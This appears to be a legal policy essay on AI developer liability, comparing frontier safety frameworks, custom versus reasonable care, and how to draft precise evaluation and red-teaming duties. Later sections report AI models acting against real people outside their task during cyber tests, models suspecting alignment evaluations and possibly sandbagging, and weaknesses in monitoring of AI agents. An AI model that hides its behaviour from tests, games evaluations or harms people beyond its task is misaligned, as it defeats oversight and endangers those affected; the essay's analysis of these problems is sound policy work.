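The argument for letting AI developers' customs set their standard of care, as courts have done for doctors, has four premises: (1) frontier developers share settled practices, (2) those practices embody expertise that judges and juries lack, (3) the law should therefore defer to them, and (4) deference would let developers know beforehand what the law requires. The fourth premise depends heavily on the first, because developers can't learn their legal duties from customs that don't exist.

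### What developers have promised

The best public evidence of shared practice comes from safety frameworks, the policies in which developers say which risks they test for and what they will do if the tests produce certain results. Twenty companies have committed to publishing one, most of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, compares the twelve that had been published by December 2025 and shows broad agreement on some subjects. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight, and a way of updating the policy. Eleven say how they will protect model weights from theft.

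Fewer companies cover the points that would probably decide a negligence case. Nine define capabilities that call for stronger safeguards, nine say when they will run evaluations, and nine set conditions for holding back a release. Eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability during an evaluation. Without it, a test can miss abilities that users later discover.

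Companies that cover the same subject also draw their lines in different places, as these six policies show.

| Company | Line drawn for biological or chemical weapons | When it tests again |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with a basic technical background | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Before any deployment that might plausibly cross a line not already dealt with |
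| Google DeepMind | Help to actors with low or medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | When a model gains meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better |
| Microsoft | Meaningful help to a moderately skilled person with a known threat, or to an expert with a new one | At least every six months |
| xAI | Release only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | No schedule |
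| Naver | No defined line | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold |

The same model could be too dangerous under one policy and acceptable under another. Meta, for example, considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so it might approve a model if an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI uses 2021 as its point of comparison, so it couldn't approve a model on the grounds that rival models offer the same help, because most of them came later.

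Developers' policies also differ in what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Google DeepMind may consider its protection of a model's weights adequate if it matches the protection of other models with similar capabilities. If the comparison includes rivals' models, a company could use a rival's weak security to justify its own.

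A framework also records what a company intends, which may not be what it does. That makes it more like a medical guideline, which many doctors don't follow, than a medical custom. Some companies state even their intentions cautiously. xAI lists procedures that it "may utilize", and Naver describes its quarterly tests as a goal.

Companies can also withdraw a promise. The Anthropic policy that METR compared committed the company to pause training if a new model needed stronger security than it had. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, a decision critics cited in a public statement reported in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Without Anthropic, the number of companies with conditions for halting development would fall from eight to seven out of twelve. If custom set the standard of care,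 that change would weaken any duty to pause for every developer. A jury applying a reasonable care standard could still ask whether pausing was sensible, and might take the old promise as a sign that Anthropic had once thought so.

### Too few firms, and too little in view

With only a dozen firms, a custom can change quickly. Suppose seven developers retest their released models every three months and five do so every six months. If two of the seven switch to six months, a company that was already on that schedule moves from the minority to the majority and satisfies the custom without running any more tests. There are so many doctors that two of them changing their habits would not change medical custom.

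The first company to build a model with a new ability has no custom to follow. Blood banks faced the same problem in the early years of AIDS, but frontier developers may face it with every major release.

Developers can read one another's frameworks before they act, whereas doctors had to guess at their colleagues' habits. But the frameworks leave out most of what a court would need, such as how long a company tested, which results it discounted and who overruled whom. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes developers' safety practices as often highly opaque. Verification is therefore left mostly to the companies and the evaluators they hire.

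Outside evaluators can see more than a published policy reveals, but only with the companies' cooperation. METR has worked with five developers on trial risk assessments, using access that the companies provided. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities. A rival trying to match Anthropic's practice could not have learned about these vulnerabilities from Anthropic's published framework.

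A plaintiff's lawyer would have a similar problem. The defendant would have to hand over its own records, but proving a custom would also require evidence from its competitors, who would probably object that their testing methods are trade secrets. The lawyer could instead call expert witnesses, but many of them would know only the companies they had worked for. The Iowa surveys of doctors suggest that such witnesses could easily be wrong about what other companies do.

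### When courts should defer to an occupation

*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) argues that customary care should replace reasonable care when three conditions are all met: practitioners have to rely on judgement because the science is uncertain, that uncertainty makes some serious harm unavoidable even when they are competent, and society needs the service anyway. Doctors can lose patients and lawyers can lose cases without having done anything wrong, and a jury that sees the bad outcome may be too quick to blame them. Customary care protects competent practitioners while leaving incompetent ones liable.

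Choi compares this with aviation in 1938, when the first Restatement of Torts classed flying as ultrahazardous because pilots could not fully control their aircraft, crashes did serious harm, and air travel was neither common nor essential. Airlines and manufacturers were therefore strictly liable. Choi thinks that if such an activity becomes essential while its risks remain serious and hard to control, courts should move to customary care. If the science later matures, they should stop deferring to custom, as they have with architects and engineers.

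On this theory, an occupation does not have to earn deference by being trustworthy. Choi notes that courts began deferring to doctors and lawyers when both professions had little prestige and were weakened by infighting, and concludes that licences, degrees and ethics codes are not required either. Choi's account fits poorly with Peters's emphasis on doctors' rising status, and with statements by judges that they deferred to doctors because they trusted them. The theory may justify the rule better than it explains the rule's history.

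Choi finds that AI work needs less deference than ordinary programming. Programmers write every line of a conventional program, and it can fail at any point, so a successful test with one input reveals little about the next. A neural network is more like a smooth curve fitted to data. Its builders typically set aside between a fifth and half of their data, train the model on the rest, and count how many of the unseen cases it gets right. If the data represent the real world, the score fairly indicates how the model will handle other cases. Developers exercise most of their judgement earlier, when they choose the data, the learning algorithm and its settings, often by trial and error. Choi considers AI a closer case than programming but still leans towards professional treatment for now.

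That description suits a model that labels X-rays better than it suits a frontier model. A developer cannot use stored answers to test whether a determined attacker will get past a chatbot's safeguards. Choi accepts that good measures for newly generated output are harder and more expensive to develop, and that models can behave strangely under attack. Frontier safety testing probably requires more judgement than the article suggests.

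The requirement of unavoidable harm is easier to meet. A model only approximates the world, so some of its errors will cause harm however carefully people build it. But this covers only some AI harms. Choi separates accidents, such as a self-driving car's collision, from harms that a developer intends, such as those from an app designed to make fake pornography. There is no reason to defer to anyone's professional judgement about how to build such an app.

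Choi's argument for deference fails on the last requirement. In early 2024 AI mostly improved services that people already had, and communities often banned it. Prominent researchers were warning that it might threaten human existence. Choi asks whether an occupation should govern itself when many of its leaders doubt that self-governance can work. He therefore recommends strict liability for the immediate future and, once AI is part of ordinary life, customary care where experts cannot agree and reasonable care where they can.

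AI has since become an ordinary tool for many people, so this part of the argument is weaker than it was. But a negligence case about a frontier model will often be about whether the developer should have tested it longer before release. People can usually keep using the previous model while they wait, whereas a patient with appendicitis needs an operation now. Delay can do harm, for instance if the new model would find security flaws before criminals did, but society's need for AI doesn't mean it needs each new model immediately.

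In a later essay on negligence, Choi views custom more favourably, calling it "arguably" a better fit for AI because practices vary widely and change quickly. Experts would have to testify publicly about what the industry does, and courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices. Choi suggests compiling a list of the worst, as the FTC and the Center for Internet Security have begun to do for cybersecurity. Developers could check their conduct against each item, so the list would give them far better notice than a general reference to custom, but it would not address careless practices that it omits.

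The choice of standard could decide cases. Rebecca Crootof, reviewing *AI Malpractice* for the online journal Jotwell, uses the example of OpenAI, which published a list of foreseeable harms in March 2023 along with its efforts to reduce them. A jury applying a reasonable care standard could find those efforts inadequate, but under a professional standard OpenAI could credibly argue that it was doing far more than most similar companies and so could not be liable for unintended harms. Crootof also worries that if judges choose the wrong standard while the technology is young, the precedent could be hard to undo.

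Crootof suggests that courts need not choose one standard for everything, since they sometimes judge medical workers by ordinary care, for example when a pharmacist mistakenly fills a prescription with the wrong drug. The same division would make sense for AI. Deciding how to test for an ability that no model has had before takes professional judgement, but remembering to run a test that the company had already scheduled does not, so a jury could assess that failure without hearing about custom.

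### Licences and commercial pressure

Some people would make AI development a profession in the legal sense, with licences. Many commentators think customary care requires licensing. Choi disagrees, but sees some value in licences as a way to keep out people who build shoddy or malicious models. AI professionals would probably also need malpractice insurance, which did not exist for them when Choi wrote, and insurers would have to experiment with the price. A licence requirement would also shrink the workforce, which worries people who fear foreign competition. Choi suggests reducing the loss of workers by licensing people already in the field based on their diplomas.

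Licensing would give AI workers a second authority to answer to. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) point out in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that a careless doctor can lose a lawsuit and also face discipline from a licensing board, whereas AI engineers do not belong to a licensed, self-regulating profession. But a licence belongs to a person, and companies decide when to release frontier models. Under OpenAI's policy, a licensed safety researcher could object to a release and the chief executive could approve it anyway. Licensing would matter more if the law required a licensed engineer to approve each release, since that engineer could lose the right to practise.

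Without that kind of independence, a custom rule would let companies under commercial pressure set the terms of their own liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that irresponsible practices at one frontier company could weaken the others' incentives to be careful. A custom rule would make this worse, because the legal standard would fall once enough companies had cut back on testing. Gibson thought such a decline unlikely in medicine, but an extra month of testing can cost an AI developer a great deal.

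The usual reasons for trusting a custom are also weak here. If criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital may never have dealt with the model's developer, so it has even less influence over the developer's practices than patients have over their doctors'. Choi could reply that the law defers to customary care because the science is uncertain, not to reward good behaviour. Uncertain science might lead a jury to judge developers unfairly, but it gives no reason to think that competing companies would choose an adequate level of care.

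### What courts have done with technical standards

Hurwitz and Lu studied how courts have used written technical standards in lawsuits about technology. They found that complying with a standard is almost never conclusive, and that failing to comply is rarely enough by itself to make a defendant liable. Written standards therefore may not be a safer guide than companies' habits, even though an outside body can draft them and anyone can read them.

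They found their sample of 107 cases by searching the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" near words about liability, and for the names of standards bodies. Hurwitz and a research assistant reviewed and summarised the cases. They gave the summaries and a detailed outline to ChatGPT, which looked for further patterns and drafted the article's two main parts. Hurwitz then revised the draft.

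Hurwitz and Lu say that their sample is not comprehensive and cannot support statistical analysis. They do not count how often each side won, and reported decisions leave out the many cases that settle. The checks on ChatGPT's work also missed at least one error, a footnote that merges two of the cases, from Pennsylvania and New York, into a single Michigan decision. The central finding is still credible because it agrees with the Restatement and with *The T.J. Hooper*.

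Two federal cases show how courts use safety standards as evidence. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), a court in Georgia let jurors consider international machine-safety standards as one factor among several, but would not instruct them that a violation was automatically negligent. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), a court in Michigan treated an electrical safety code and the company's internal standards the same way. Breaking a condition in a federal permit, by contrast, supported a finding of negligence per se.

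Compliance protected defendants much more when a legislature had said it should. Michigan made compliance a nearly complete defence in lawsuits over drugs that the Food and Drug Administration had approved. Texas created a presumption in favour of carmakers that met federal safety standards, but let plaintiffs rebut it by showing a standard was inadequate.

Courts also consider when a standard was published. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's Supreme Court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let a plaintiff use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. An AI standard could easily appear a year after the release in dispute. It might then help show that a developer could have run a certain test, without showing that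 the developer should have known to run it.

Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to reach juries mainly through expert witnesses, who will use them to explain what competent development looks like and which precautions were feasible. They do not expect courts to treat the standards as defining the duty of care in the near term. They reason that a custom deserves respect when it reflects long experience, and people are writing AI standards before much of that experience exists. American railways, by comparison, had decades of accidents before their trade association's standards for brakes and couplers became federal law.

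The main disagreement with Choi is over whether AI developers' customs should set their standard of care. Both sides agree that the science of AI safety is immature. Choi takes that as a reason to protect developers from second-guessing, while Hurwitz and Lu take it as a reason to doubt that developers' customs contain much knowledge. Choi is right that jurors may blame a developer for an accident nobody could have prevented. But a judge can reduce that danger by requiring expert evidence, without also ruling that whatever most developers do is careful enough.

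Hurwitz and Lu found no strong parallel in their cases to the deference courts give doctors, and they think courts may be less willing to defer to AI engineers, who are unlicensed. But the absence of a parallel is weak evidence, because their published search terms concentrate on industry standards and defective products and so would have missed most cases about professional malpractice.

### Whether a baseline already exists

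Kierans and colleagues are more confident in voluntary standards. They argue that the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may already carry legal weight, because American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, not just common practice. Van der Merwe and colleagues likewise say that courts generally treat failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

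These claims are compatible with the 107 cases as long as "legal weight" means weight as evidence. If reasonable practice prevails over common practice, a developer that follows NIST's guidance can still lose. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts will often find a developer negligent for ignoring a standard, but Hurwitz and Lu think ignoring one is seldom enough by itself. The answer probably depends on how specific the standard is and how many companies follow it.

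NIST's framework is not very specific, and Choi notes that NIST does not offer it as a checklist. Kierans and colleagues themselves want six improvements, including detailed governance templates and a requirement to document why a company accepted a particular risk. A plaintiff could use the present version against a developer that had no process for identifying risks, but it would not help a jury decide whether a company that spent 40 hours on an evaluation should have spent 400.

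A developer's own framework may be more useful as evidence because it is more specific. Hurwitz and Lu cite a Massachusetts case for the principle that departing from one's own safety policy can be evidence of negligence if it increases the risk. They add that courts are more reluctant to find that a policy created a new legal duty, and typically ask whether someone relied on the policy or whether it made matters worse. Developers worried about either result have a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

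Custom can still supply a minimum. All twelve companies in METR's comparison describe safeguards for released models, and eleven describe security for their weights. A developer that released a frontier model with neither could hardly claim surprise at a finding of negligence, just as Wyndham could not credibly claim surprise about missing firewalls. Where the twelve policies differ, a court that deferred to custom would have to choose between two versions of the medical rule. If it required what most developers do, a company would have to find out what its competitors were doing in private, and the majority practice might change before its next release. If it accepted any practice with respectable minority support, most companies could simply follow their own published policies. They would have excellent notice of the standard, but a weak policy could pass if a few competitors had similar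 ones.

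## Stating a duty to evaluate models precisely

A legislature that doesn't want to take its standard of care from developers has to write its own. The obvious wording, "evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities before release", leaves eight choices open: which risk to look for, which test to use, which version of the model to test, how much effort to put into elicitation, what result requires action, who runs the test, when to repeat it, and what to do afterwards. After an accident, an expert witness could fault the developer's choice on any of them.

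### What current practice settles

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for system cards, also called model reports. It lists 28 things to disclose about a chemical or biological benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) then checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so they represent better than typical practice.

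A duty to evaluate models needs more detail than the name of a risk, such as "biological weapons". STREAM asks developers to describe the attacker, the means of attack and the model ability that would help the attacker. Its hypothetical example is a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Companies set different risk thresholds and sometimes change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists two risks whose thresholds had been updated since the previous report in February.

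Even when everyone agrees on the risk, the format of a test can change the result. All three 2025 reports used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether a model can find what went wrong in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had o3 pick one correct answer from a list, and it scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. If a law had set a limit of 50%, both models would have exceeded it in the easier format but not in the harder one. The easier format also didn't show o3's improvement over o1.

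Official guidance mostly leaves this choice to the tester. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network with ten government members, tells outside evaluators to explain why a benchmark measures what they want to know. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) gives a four-stage method for building assessments around an organisation's own objectives. That flexibility helps a business choosing software, but a developer facing a fine needs to know which assessment the regulator will accept. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

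The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, is somewhat more demanding. NAAIMES notes that the Code's Appendix 3 requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The score should reflect the model rather than a fault in the test, it should hold in the real world, and someone else should be able to reproduce it. An inspector can check reproducibility by repeating the test, but external validity is much harder to check because experts can disagree about how well a virology quiz predicts what a criminal could do in a laboratory.

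Practice is clearer about which version of a model to test. STREAM asks developers to identify the version, say whether it is the one they released, and list the active safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes it as standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards used in released models. This is sensible because attackers may get round those safeguards. Timing remains difficult. A developer that tests an unfinished version has more time to act on the results, but the finished model may be more capable, and McCaslin and colleagues concede that there is no well-established method for estimating the difference. A duty that begins at release also would not cover models used only internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google,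 Meta and OpenAI, so testing before internal use is at least possible.

Developers have been vaguest about what result should trigger action. Under STREAM, they should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. None of the three 2025 reports gave concrete conditions that would have proved its conclusions wrong. METR had extensive non-public data when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a well-informed reviewer can say only that a model has plausibly crossed a threshold, a regulator can't fairly fine a company for crossing it.

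Developers also decide who runs the tests and on what terms. METR (2026) summarised its work on Claude Mythos 5.1 in the model's system card. It explained that its agreement was unpaid, that it had 10 business days of access for its own tests, and that it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. The US government also tests some models. Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* reports that NIST's AI centre signed agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

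Companies' frameworks differ on when to repeat tests, and the reporting standards contain almost nothing about what should follow a bad result. STREAM covers how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release, but not what it should have decided. The NAAIMES guide excludes the interpretation of results, so a legislator has to decide the legal consequence with little help from testing experts.

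### A sample clause

A clause that made all eight choices might read:

> An evaluator approved by the agency shall test a covered model before the developer first gives anyone outside the company access to it, and every six months afterwards. The test shall consist of 200 questions drawn at random from the agency's bank of virology troubleshooting questions. The developer shall supply the version it offers or intends to offer, with its safeguards against dangerous answers removed. The evaluator shall use the prompts and tools in Schedule A. If the model answers at least half of the questions correctly in the first complete run, the developer shall not offer it to anyone outside the company without the safeguards in Schedule B.

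A developer can tell beforehand what this clause requires without seeing the questions, because it knows the subject, format, limit and consequence. Keeping the questions secret also stops developers from training a model on the answers. NIST has started a programme that tests models on hidden data for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The agency would need to publish practice questions of similar difficulty so that developers could estimate their results early.

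Two inspectors would agree about most of what happened, because they could check that the evaluator used the right version and followed Schedule A, and they could count the correct answers. They might still disagree about whether the model is over the limit, because a second set of 200 questions could give a different result.

The hardest question is whether compliance would reduce risk. The clause helps if a high score means the model could really assist an attacker, and if the safeguards in Schedule B work and stay on. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, says Anthropic disclosed that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. The clause would also do nothing about risks outside virology. A legislature could add similar clauses for other subjects, but each would need its own question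 bank and limit.

### How chance affects a score

Suppose that the model would answer 47% of all the questions in the agency's bank correctly. Its true rate is below the limit, but each run uses only 200 questions, and some selections suit the model better than others. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from the true rate, is

√(0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 percentage points. The limit is only 3 points above the true rate, so the model scores 50% or more in roughly one run in five. A model with a true rate of 53% escapes with a score below 50% almost as often.

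Under the clause as drafted, a developer could have to install expensive safeguards because of an unlucky selection of questions, while a rival with a more capable model would not. Allowing retries would make this problem worse, because a developer whose model had a true rate of 53% would have about a 63% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The clause therefore counts only the first complete run.

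A confidence rule leaves a margin for chance by requiring a score so low that a model at the 50% limit would be unlikely to get it. With 200 questions and the usual 95% confidence level, that means at most 87 correct answers, or 43.5%. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% scores that low in about one run in 26, and a more capable model does so less often. The drafter would replace "50% or more of the questions" with "more than 87 of the questions". The developer would have an exact number to aim for, and the public would rarely be exposed to a model over the limit because it scored low by chance.

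Under this margin, the model with a true rate of 47% fails in about four runs out of five, even though it is below the limit, because 200 questions are too few to distinguish 47% from 50% reliably. With about 1,700 questions, the same model would pass about four times in five. The law could let a developer who thinks its model is only just under the limit pay for the longer test.

A fine should require a margin in the other direction. Suppose the agency retests a released model with 200 new questions to decide whether to fine the developer for exceeding the limit. If the law required at least 113 correct answers before a fine, the model with a true rate of 47% would reach that number in less than 0.5% of runs. A score from 88 to 112 could lead to a longer test or compulsory safeguards, but not to a penalty. Two inspectors could still get results on either side of 87, but neither result alone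 would lead to a fine.

These calculations assume that each run uses fresh questions. If the evaluator reused the same 200, repeated runs would show how well the model does on those questions, not on virology problems in general. According to a summary by Future Ethics, a NIST report on benchmark statistics (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluations conflate these two kinds of accuracy and that their confidence intervals often don't match the kind being estimated. A statute with a confidence rule should therefore specify how the evaluator selects questions and calculates the margin.

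### Why effort is harder to specify

Elicitation can change a score much more than chance does. In an example that McCaslin and colleagues invented to show good reporting, a model scores 47% under standard conditions and 53% with extra scaffolding, which is software that helps the model plan and carry out a task. Adding more computing time and taking the best of five attempts raises the score to 64%. McCaslin and colleagues also cite research on real models, in which individual techniques raised some scores enough to rival those of much larger models.

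Under the sample clause, a drafter has to choose one of these conditions. A confidence rule won't help with that choice, because adding questions makes the estimate for a condition more precise without showing whether it is the right condition to measure. The best-of-five result may exaggerate the danger, since an attacker would need some way to recognise the best of the five answers.

Schedule A solves the problem of agreement by fixing the prompts and tools. But criminals can use other prompts and tools, and a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. NAAIMES recommends the same scoring criteria for every model, but accepts that evaluators may have to adapt the prompts to a model to find out what it can do. The evaluator should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. An inspector could then see what the evaluator tried, but couldn't tell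 from the records what a better evaluator would have done.

A law could instead require "reasonable" or "state-of-the-art" elicitation. That would keep up with new methods, but experts would again have to argue in court over what counts as reasonable effort, which the clause was meant to define. A minimum number of hours would be clearer. McCaslin and colleagues give another example, in which a hypothetical team spent 240 person-hours developing ways round a model's safeguards. An inspector could check the timesheets, but a skilled person might find more in 20 hours than an unimaginative team would in 240.

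It might be better to measure effort by its results, which would avoid having to define good elicitation in words. The law could give an outside team ten business days to beat the first score, using a fixed budget and new questions. On a 200-question test, with scores near the limit, the difference between two equally good efforts would have a standard error of about 5 points. If the outside team scored more than 10 points higher, which would happen by chance only about one time in 40, its score would become the official result. The rule would still depend on finding a capable outside team, and both teams could score low because they missed the same technique.

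More realistic elicitation can also make the test dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave AI agents internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation because real attackers would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real people or systems outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work only after tightening internet controls and adding real-time monitoring. A statute that required testers to copy an attacker's tools exactly could force them to take the same risk. For cyber tests, the schedule of permitted tools should therefore come with a schedule of precautions.

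### Whether passing means safe

A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is most informative when the test is easy. If a model can't answer laboratory questions that undergraduates can, it probably can't guide a novice through making a pathogen. McCaslin and colleagues use this reasoning in their sample text. They treat a score below 60%, which science undergraduates achieved, as strong evidence that a model lacks the ability. They treat a higher score as only weak evidence that the model has it, because a multiple-choice test is much easier than laboratory work.

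Frontier models are becoming too capable for the tests that can provide this reassurance. Evaluators call a test saturated when strong models score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). It couldn't find a limit with those tasks, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to find one by testing alone. METR still judged that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

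The speed of progress gives a rough idea of how long a new test will last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, so if a test's tasks were ten times longer than current models can manage, models would complete half of them about a year later. Amending a statute takes longer than that, so a law that names a particular test should give the agency power to replace it and specify when the agency must do so. For instance, a test could expire once any model answers 90% of the questions correctly.

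The duty remains clear even when a test is saturated. Under the sample clause, every new model would exceed the limit, and every developer would know that it needed the safeguards in Schedule B. But the test would no longer help anyone decide which models needed stronger protection, and safety would depend entirely on the safeguards.

In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low in July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's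 methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, which makes the criticism more credible, since the company had no reason to allow an unfairly harsh version. The review's conclusion is reassuring about the models it covered but worrying about later ones, because the argument that a model is safe since it can't do much doesn't carry over to a more capable successor.

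Tests of what a model tends to do have a further weakness, because the model may behave differently when it suspects a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't prove that suspicion made the model behave better. But if a model suspects a test almost every time, evaluators have few runs without suspicion to compare with the rest. A law that required harmful attempts to occur in fewer than 1% of test conversations would be definite, but a pass might reveal little about how the model behaves with real users.

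The developers acknowledge this problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses test awareness as part of the question of whether results hold outside the test, and describes monitoring during training and use as well as fixed tests. Among the limitations of its risk assessment, Anthropic lists the possibility that test awareness is more common than it believes. Capability tests could have the same problem if a model deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

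In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. During one of the UK institute's cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. A statute could adopt the recommendation as a rule, so that a developer could not dismiss a harmful action on the grounds that the model believed nobody was real. Good behaviour by a model that suspected a simulation would deserve less weight, but how much less is a matter of judgement.

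Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. This is a strong objection to a numerical limit on a model's tendencies, but it has less force against the virology clause, which concerns what a model can do. Legislators should expect to write more exact duties about models' abilities than about their tendencies.

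### A duty to test and report

A law can avoid some of these difficulties by requiring developers to run a test and report the result, without requiring a particular score. A developer knows whether it ran the test on time, disclosed every run, and stated the margin of error, and inspectors can check this against its records. The developer can report uncertainty about what the score means without making the duty itself uncertain. Such a duty would also partly answer Ramakrishnan's worry that fear of liability discourages developers from investigating risks, because a developer could no longer protect itself by not testing.

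STREAM shows that most of this duty can be definite, though some of its 28 items are clearer than others. Anyone can check whether a report states the number of questions, but it is harder to decide whether it describes elicitation "in sufficient detail". McCaslin and colleagues tried to reduce the need for such judgements by having five people score two real reports with a draft of the standard, then clarifying the wording. Reed and colleagues still found some subjective judgement unavoidable when they applied the finished version. Two of the three scored most evaluations independently, and all three then met to resolve disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. A legislature could attach penalties to the items that assessors can score without a vote and leave the others as guidance.

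The 2025 reports would have had trouble meeting even the clearer items. For one test, the o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 items that applied. The best result for any test in the Claude Opus 4 report was 11 of 23, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 5 of 19. But at least one company had already partly or fully satisfied 16 of the 23 items, so developers could meet much of the standard by adopting one another's better practices. All three reports lacked the other seven items, which include example questions and full details of elicitation.

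A developer can comply with a reporting duty and still do bad work. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet their standard even if the evaluations it describes are highly flawed, provided that outsiders can see the flaws. The benefit therefore depends on someone competent reading the report. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research and development. METR found that the report's staff survey had too small a sample to show much about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

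Secrecy can remove much of this benefit. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. As a result, readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. A statute could require the developer to give the regulator an unredacted copy and to list publicly what it had withheld. STREAM has a similar arrangement. If details are too dangerous to publish, the developer shows them to an independent body, and the public report includes that body's statement about them.

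## Stating duties to red-team and to deploy in stages

The test in the virology clause measures what a model can do with its safeguards removed. If the score is too high, the developer must add safeguards, and someone must then check that they work. Developers mostly do this by red-teaming. A legislature could require red-teaming through a duty of effort, which specifies the hours of testing, the number of testers, their access to the model, and their independence from the developer. Or it could impose a duty of result, which specifies the outcome, for example that the testers found no serious failure.

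### Effort and result

As with elicitation, an inspector can verify the hours spent on red-teaming, but the hours are weak evidence of whether the safeguards work. Anthropic's experience in June 2026 shows how weak that evidence can be. On 9 June it released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked much work on cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted partners, had some of those safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch.

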